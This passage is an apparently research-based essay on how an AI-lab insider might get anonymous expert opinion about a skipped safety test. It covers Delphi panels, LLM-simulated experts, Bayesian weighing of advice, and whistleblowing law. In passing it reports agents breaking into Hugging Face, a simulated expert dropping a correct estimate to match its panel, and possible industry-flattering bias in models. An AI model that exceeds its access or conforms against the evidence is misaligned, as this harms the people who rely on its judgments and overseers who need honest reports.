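They call disagreement about vulnerability largely factual. They defined vulnerability as how much someone depends on or deals with AI and how badly a failure would hurt them, so better evidence could in principle settle the disagreement. They think people disagree about responsibility largely because of their values. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power and data should answer for harm that arises when AI agents interact. More evidence would not settle this, because it depends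 on how much blame a distant cause deserves.

The distinction is useful, but the questionnaire blurred it by asking for a single rating of responsibility, which it defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Only obligation is clearly a matter of values. In the comments on discrimination, one expert held infrastructure providers highly responsible because many developers switch on the provider's bias-detection tool and trust it. Another could not see how to hold providers responsible without giving up privacy. The first expert made a factual claim about what developers do and the second weighed one value against another, but their ratings would not show this difference.

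Ana's governance question, about who should be able to waive a promised test, also mixes fact and value. AIWI could split it into three questions, which are who knows enough to judge the update, who could actually stop the release, and who ought to decide. It could then run another round on only the first two.

More rounds may not fix an ambiguous question either. For the risk "AI welfare and rights", some experts rated harm to AI systems and others rated harm to people. Two rounds of feedback did not clear this up, and the researchers left the ratings out of their main charts.

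### Two small panels on AI-assisted hacking

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a panel closer in size to Ana's for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but two could not come and two left after an hour. The other seven answered everything, but the researchers excluded two of them for misinterpreting the question.

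The experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, and showed them the hardest hacking exercise the model could solve. For each of five exercises, the experts spent seven and a half minutes on a first estimate, five on discussion and two and a half on a revised estimate. This was a fast version of the IDEA protocol, and the experts held their discussions in two separate groups. These were their estimates for the fourth exercise:

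| Group | Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55% | 60% |
| A | 3 | 40% | 55% |
| A | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 5 | 35% | 33% |
| B | 7 | 32% | 33% |

Each group's answers moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. On the first three exercises, the gap shrank. Someone who consulted only group A would have heard 58%, and someone who consulted only group B would have heard 33%, in each case from experts who nearly agreed with one another.

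Group A reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware development is messy, and that solving isolated exercises would help little with it. Ana's experts could disagree in the same way about whether a high score on a biological test means that a model would help someone in a real laboratory.

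Discussion was very useful on the easiest exercise, where it probably cleared up a misunderstanding. One expert first estimated 75%, while everyone else estimated between 25% and 35%. After five minutes of discussion, that expert said 30%. The experts also asked what defences the victim had and how long the criminals could take. Ana's experts would probably have similar questions, and she might not be able to answer them without revealing confidential information.

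Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ran a slower panel on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Other researchers cite this study under the name of a co-author, Steve Barrett. Nine of the 43 experts approached accepted (21%), almost the same rate as in the 272-expert study. At that rate, AIWI would have to approach about 35 people to fill a panel of seven, and each of them might learn what the question was about.

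Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each, they gave a best guess, a range and their reasons. They then discussed the results in a workshop led by superforecasters and estimated everything again. A process like this takes weeks or months.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Some also seemed to ignore how unusual their own views were. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was only 0.38 on average, and 0.08 for one expert.

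*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) later analysed how the nine experts' answers changed. The spread of answers fell by about a quarter between the rounds, but the experts mentioned the panel's average or feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz concluded that the experts had moved towards the average without saying so. If so, asking Ana's experts why they changed their ratings may not reveal who was conforming.

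### Language models as the experts

Lorenz and Fritz mainly wanted to find out whether language models could replace human panellists. In their simulated Delphi, one model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each expert gives an estimate with reasons. The model also plays the facilitator and writes a summary, and the experts then revise their estimates. A simulated version of the ransomware panel took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

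To measure accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests. They hid one score, gave the model the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Test | Correlation with the true scores | Average error (percentage points) | Error from guessing the average of the other scores |
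|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95 to 0.97 | 5.7 to 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 to 0.93 | 4.9 to 5.6 | 16.7 |

These are good results, and both models are now well behind the best ones. But the simulated experts judged their own uncertainty poorly. The range from their lowest to their highest plausible value contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

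This test also had only one round and no feedback, so its results are evidence about the models' knowledge rather than about Delphi. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues tried a second round with their simulated experts but dropped it after finding that it did not significantly change the quality of the estimates.

Feedback clearly did harm in one case. According to the briefing for the ransomware panel, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The experts had to estimate how AI would change the average ransom, but the question was unclear about whether to count victims who pay nothing. Counting them lowers the starting figure to about $165,000. The human experts left them out, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel included them.

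The fifth simulated expert in the Claude panel read the question correctly and estimated $575,000. After the facilitator noted in a summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, this expert cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the expert that read the question correctly kept its answer and explained the ambiguity. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, both panels read it correctly.

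On the malware question, GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from human group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Such agreement does not show that either panel is right. The models matched the human panels less closely on open-ended quantities. Starting from a baseline of ten criminal groups, the panels estimated how many there would be if criminals had the most capable AI in the study. The median estimate was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude.

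### What happened when the names were missing

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the accuracy test with less information, which is roughly what Ana does when she anonymises her question. This table shows how well the estimates correlated with the true scores. For BountyBench, the figures are averages within each type of task, so they are lower than the overall correlation.

| Test | Anonymous numbers only | With names and descriptions |
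|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The negative correlations are probably a side effect of the set-up. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so anyone who guesses near that average will guess lowest when the hidden score is highest. Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, since a description of the test without the names hardly helped.

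Human experts may handle an anonymised question better than the models did. The names mattered so much here because the models already knew a lot about the agents, and without the names they had only a list of numbers. Ana's threshold question leaves out her employer's name but keeps the technical features an expert needs, and the name may add little to those. Human experts can also ask for a missing fact, or give one answer for each possibility.

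A narrower warning does seem to carry over, which is that experts can give fluent reasons without having the facts they need. A simulated expert given only anonymous numbers still justified its estimate neatly, saying the scores formed a "rough performance ladder" with a gap in it. Ana's experts could do the same, which is another reason to ask for their assumptions.

### Could Ana ask a model on her own computer?

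Unlike any human panel, a model on Ana's own computer would let her describe the skipped test in full, because nothing she typed would leave the machine once she had downloaded the model and disconnected from the internet. A chatbot on a company's website would be much riskier, because her question would go to the company's servers, and that company might be her employer.

Even an offline model would not be perfectly safe. Ana's contract may forbid her to put confidential information on a private device, and if her employer sued her, it could demand any records she had kept. But no outsider would learn that she had asked, which AIWI cannot guarantee.

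It is less clear whether the answer would be good enough. Lorenz and Fritz found that two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were about as accurate as the two frontier models. But both open-weight models came out after the three tests did, so their training data may include some of the scores. Kimi K2.5 also has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary laptop has. To run a model on her laptop, Ana would need one much smaller than any that Lorenz and Fritz tested.

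Shared errors are a bigger problem. In the simulated ransomware panels, different experts played by the same model were 2.4 points apart on average in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. The same expert played by different models was 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 after feedback. So five experts simulated by one model mostly repeat that model's answer. By the formula for Ana's human panel, if their errors correlated at 0.9, they would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts.

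Using several different models helps. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss questions in groups of three until they agreed. The tasks included estimating how many discs were in a jar and forecasting the football World Cup. On every task, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first answers. On the jar task, discussion also helped more than showing the models one another's estimates.

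Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion on either of the two tasks where the researchers tried it. On three of the four tasks, the best single model beat the mixed groups. But the best model was Google's on two of those tasks and Anthropic's on the third, so nobody could have known in advance which one to trust. Ana would therefore do better with three models from different developers than with one model playing three experts. She could not download the small models used in this experiment, so she would have to find others.

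Independence is also hard to get. A model has no salary or shares to protect, but its developer chose what it learned and how it should behave, and could have made it too reassuring about the industry. None of these studies tested for this bias. Ana could avoid her employer's models, but every capable model comes from an AI developer, and other developers may skip the same tests.

A local model is therefore a poor replacement for human experts, especially on ethical questions, which none of the accuracy tests covered. It could still be very useful to Ana before she writes to AIWI. She could copy Lorenz and Fritz's experiment by asking the model her anonymised question and then again with all the facts. If the answer changes, the anonymised version has left out something important, and she can ask the human experts to explain how their answer depends on it. If the answer stays the same, that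 is only weak reassurance, because the model may have missed the same point twice.

She could also have the model list every way a reader might interpret her question. The simulated ransomware panels exposed an ambiguity that the human experts' estimates had not revealed. An ambiguity wastes much less effort if she finds it before seven people have spent a week answering.

Ana should keep the model's answer from the human experts so that it does not influence their first ratings. The experts may also be tempted to consult a model themselves. If several of them used the same one, its mistakes could look like agreement among the experts. Using an online model would also send Ana's question to another company. AIWI could ask the experts not to use AI until they have given their first answers, and to use only offline models after that.

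If the release is tomorrow and no expert is free, a local model may be the only adviser Ana has. She should ask it what would make the skipped test matter and check its answers against what she knows about the update, because she can't verify its estimate of the danger.

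## What an outside opinion can settle

Suppose Ana's biologist replies that an earlier test reveals little about a model that has since had much more training. Ana still doesn't know whether her company's model is dangerous. The biologist has judged a kind of practice from a few sentences Ana wrote, without seeing the model or hearing the company's side.

An expert opinion is one of four things she may need:

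| What Ana needs | What it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | How worrying is a practice like this? | Knowledge of the field |
| Factual investigation | What did the company do, and what can the updated model do? | Documents, interviews and access to the model |
| Legal advice | Is the practice lawful, and what can Ana safely do about it? | The facts, her contract and the right country's law |
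| Decision | What should Ana do? | As much of the above as she can get, and her own view of the risks worth taking |

METR investigated the facts after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought METR in. Third Opinion's experts don't get that kind of access.

The biologist and the lawyer can also give conflicting answers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who called for a "right to warn" in 2024 complained that whistleblower law did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

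AIWI does not guarantee that an expert's assessment is correct, and says that Third Opinion is not a whistleblower support service. Its experts must never advise anyone to break a contract, which is a sensible rule because they haven't seen the contract. But if none of them suggests telling outsiders about the skipped test, they may be following that rule rather than judging the danger to be small.

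### How far should an opinion move her?

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that her concern is serious. Suppose also that her biologist flags 80% of serious concerns, but also flags 20% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

Out of 100 insiders in Ana's position, 30 would have serious concerns, and the biologist would warn 24 of them. The other 70 would have harmless concerns, and the biologist would warn 14 of them. So 24 of the 38 warnings would be correct, and a warning should raise Ana's estimate that her concern is serious from 30% to 63%. The biologist would reassure the remaining 62 people, six of them wrongly, so a reassurance should lower her estimate to about 10%.

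This calculation is quicker with odds. A warning is four times as likely when the concern is serious as when it isn't (80% versus 20%), so it multiplies the odds by four. Ana starts with odds of 3 to 7, and one warning makes them 12 to 7. A warning from a second, independent expert makes them 48 to 7, or 87%. A reassurance divides the odds by four.

If the second expert makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the second warning adds nothing. Real experts probably fall somewhere between that and full independence. If the second expert repeats the first one's view half the time and judges independently the other half, the second warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

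| What Ana hears | Chance that the concern is serious |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One reassurance | 10% |
| One warning | 63% |
| Two warnings from experts who share all their errors | 63% |
| Two warnings, where the second expert repeats the first half the time | 72% |
| Two warnings from independent experts | 87% |
| One warning and one reassurance | 30% |

The last row is the same whether the second expert is fully independent or repeats the first expert's opinion half the time. An expert who disagrees with a colleague can't have been repeating them, so the disagreement counts as much as a fully independent expert's would, even when agreement would count for less.

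Ana should treat these percentages as rough, because nobody knows how often experts are right about concerns like hers. If experts flag 65% of serious concerns and 35% of harmless ones, a warning from one expert raises her estimate of the probability that her concern is serious to only 44%.

Her question may also have left out something important. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it did, and that the biologist would then be as likely to warn as to reassure, whatever the truth. With the original accuracy figures, a warning raises her estimate to 55% instead of 63%.

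She can also count the same evidence twice without noticing. If her 30% already reflects an article the biologist wrote, the biologist's warning may mostly repeat it.

### Reading a split panel

If the experts are independent and equally reliable, each reassurance cancels one warning. A panel of seven that splits four to three in favour of warning has the same effect as a single warning, and Ana's estimate should be 63%. If one of the four changed sides, it should be 10%. A close vote is too fragile to base a decision on, so she should look at why the experts disagree.

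The experts may be assuming different facts. If the three who reassure Ana all assume that the update added no biological data, and she knows that it added a lot, then all seven are effectively warning her.

Experts may also differ in how easily they worry. Suppose one expert flags 95% of serious concerns but also 60% of harmless ones. A warning from this person should raise Ana's estimate from 30% to only 40%, while a reassurance should lower it to 5%. To find out who worries this easily, she could have AIWI ask each expert for an example of a similar practice they consider acceptable. If an expert can't think of one, their warning is probably weak evidence.

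If the experts agree about the danger but disagree about how much danger a company may accept, calculating a probability can't settle their disagreement, and Ana has to decide whose values she shares.

### False alarms and false reassurance

If Ana acts on a harmless concern, she could delay a good product, damage her reputation and make her colleagues less willing to listen next time. If she ignores a serious one, a dangerous model could be released.

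One way to weigh these mistakes is to compare the loss from acting on a harmless concern, *F*, with the loss from ignoring a serious one, *M*. Acting makes sense when the chance that the concern is serious is above *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold depends on what "acting" means. Asking a manager why nobody ran the test risks little. If Ana thinks ignoring a serious problem would be nine times as bad as asking a needless question, she should ask whenever the chance of a serious problem is above 10%. One reassurance leaves that chance at almost exactly 10%, so she might as well ask. If she is considering going to a journalist, and thinks a groundless public accusation would be twice as bad as silence about a real danger, her threshold is 67%. It would take two independent warnings to pass that.

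False reassurance is also harder to discover than a false alarm. If Ana raises a false alarm at work, someone who knows more will probably correct her. But if an expert wrongly reassures her, she drops the matter, AIWI deletes the conversation, and she and the expert may never learn of the mistake.

Timing can produce this kind of mistake even when the expert reasons well. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises press reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Insiders said that testers had once not found dangerous capabilities until two months into a six-month testing period, and that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models rather than the ones it released. An expert who saw only the first month's results could reasonably have found nothing to worry about. So Ana should ask anyone who reassures her what new evidence would change their mind, and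 then watch for it.

### Expert first or lawyer first?

AIWI's article about the whistleblower cases it has collected advises insiders to get legal and expert guidance before they raise anything internally or contact anyone outside. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends independent legal counsel before escalating a high-stakes concern. But in Third Opinion's process, the lawyer comes last, after the experts have answered. AIWI is itself an outside contact, so if Ana followed its general advice strictly, she would see a lawyer before writing to Third Opinion.

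Ana can tell a lawyer everything under legal privilege. The lawyer can read her contract, check whether her question might breach it, and tell her how to keep records lawfully. In its current policy on raising concerns, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority, meaning regulators, law enforcement, legislators and similar public bodies. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, and this covers disclosure to an academic biologist, who is not an outside authority.

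A recent dispute shows how dangerous outside contact can be. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News, the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes.

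Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Koch runs an organisation that campaigns on this issue. But either version is a reason to see a lawyer early. If the researchers are right, even contact that is part of someone's job can end in dismissal. If the researchers mishandled information, as OpenAI says, a lawyer could help Ana avoid that kind of mistake.

The argument for seeing the expert first is that a lawyer can't tell Ana whether the skipped test matters. Lawyers who work for free have limited time and may turn away someone who isn't sure anything is wrong. Ana may also find calling a lawyer such a big step that she does nothing.

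Tom's question about publishing evals is general enough that starting with the experts seems fine. Ana's concern involves a possible breach of a public commitment and an approaching release, so she should probably talk briefly with a lawyer first.

### The case for asking the company first

Only people inside Ana's company can find out what happened. Someone on the testing team might tell her in five minutes that they ran the test last week under another name. No outside expert could tell her that, just as nobody Labenz consulted could tell him about OpenAI's unreleased controls.

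Most whistleblowers start this way, and Transformer's article on AI whistleblowing reports that they generally raise a concern more than once before they approach the media.

Companies may benefit too. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and fewer, smaller government fines. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits and fines, because companies whose staff feel able to speak up may be better run in other ways.

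The main argument against going to the company first is the risk of retaliation. AIWI cites research in which more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower law involved people who had reported internally. That figure is little help in judging the risk unless we know what share of all whistleblowers report internally. If 75% do, internal reporters are about three times as likely as others to end up in such a case, but if 95% do, they are about half as likely. The share may well be very high, since most people who raise a problem at work never take it outside.

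The legal disadvantage is clearer. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, does not cover retaliation against someone who has reported internally but not to the SEC.

How safe it is to report internally also depends on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It rates their whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10, partly on what companies disclosed in a survey. These are the five highest scores:

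| Company | What the public can read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No separate policy, but Google's code of conduct describes reporting channels | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A 13-page policy on misconduct and AI safety concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy, with rules on AI risks in development | 4.7 |
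| xAI | No policy | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may partly reflect secrecy. The institute also appears to have wrongly given OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting. OpenAI says in its policy that its Integrity Line lets staff report anonymously and lets the company write back without learning who they are. Full marks on that item would put OpenAI roughly level with Anthropic.

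No company scored points for measuring how well its system works or for monitoring for retaliation for a full year after an investigation. The institute thought Meta undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

If Ana worked at Anthropic, the published policy would help her only if the promised test was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not published.

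If Ana worked at OpenAI, the company's response would depend largely on what she called her concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge such reports within two business days and generally promises an update within 30 days. For an "AI safety concern", the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. Ana's managers skipped the test deliberately, so if an internal policy required the test, she should say so in her report.

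Going to the company first also makes Ana an obvious suspect if her question to the biologist later leaks. For a small doubt, she should still just ask a colleague. For a serious concern, it seems safer to see a lawyer briefly, then consult the experts, and raise the matter internally afterward with better arguments.

### Professions that publish anonymised cases

Engineers and journal editors have had bodies that comment on anonymised cases for decades. Three of them publish much more than Third Opinion does:

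| Body | Who answers | What it publishes | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers | A small board of licensed engineers | The facts with names removed, the relevant parts of the society's code, the reasoning and a conclusion | Decades of opinions that anyone can criticise, but apparently no study of what happened to the people who asked |
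| Case forum of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) | Journal editors, publishers and members of COPE's council, in a discussion | The case, the advice and often a follow-up on what the editor did | Follow-ups on individual cases and counts of cases by topic, but apparently no test of whether the advice improved outcomes |
| Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), which began in Britain | A panel of volunteer structural and fire safety experts | Reports with identifying details removed, and the panel's comments | Examples of influence, but apparently no controlled evaluation |

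The engineering board's published opinions are precedents that engineers can consult without telling anyone. In Case 82-5, an engineer at a defence company had complained internally about a subcontractor's poor work and excessive costs. His managers rejected the complaints and eventually put him on probation. The board concluded that he had an ethical right to keep pressing or to go to the authorities, but no duty to do so. It noted that the case involved wasted public money rather than a danger to public safety. An engineer with a similar problem today can read the opinion in ten minutes and see that the answer might be different if lives were at risk.

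The board relies on the facts people send it, which is also Third Opinion's main weakness. COPE's forum also usually hears only the editor's side, but its follow-ups can show when advice did not work.

CROSS differs more from Third Opinion, because its main aim is to warn the whole profession rather than advise the person who reports. Its staff know who reporters are and remove identifying details before the panel sees a report. Publishing a warning does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2019, a committee that worked alongside CROSS issued an alert about a lightweight concrete used in roofs, after a school roof in Kent had collapsed. Four years later, in 2023, the government told more than 100 schools and colleges in England to close buildings that contained it.

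### What Third Opinion loses by publishing no cases

An insider whose question AIWI's experts have already answered still has to wait weeks, because they can't look up the earlier answer. Outsiders can't spot bad advice or check whether AIWI tends to choose alarmist experts. If people at four companies ask about the same practice, only AIWI and perhaps a few experts will notice. Without follow-ups, AIWI can't learn how often its experts are right, so nobody can replace the invented 80% and 20% with real figures.

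AIWI has better reasons for secrecy than the other three bodies. There are far more engineers and journal editors than frontier AI insiders, so removing the names from a case protects an engineer or editor much better than it protects an insider.

But AIWI could recover some of the value without publishing anyone's case. It could write 30 common threshold questions itself, such as when a developer should repeat a safety test, and publish several experts' answers to each. Nobody could infer from these that an insider had asked, and some insiders would find what they needed without contacting AIWI. AIWI could also add real questions, with consent and after a long delay, and readers couldn't tell which ones they were.

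Checking whether the advice is accurate would be harder. AIWI could invite insiders to report anonymously a year later whether their concern turned out to be serious. Many would not reply, and some still wouldn't know. Those who dropped a concern after a false reassurance would be the least likely to have found out.
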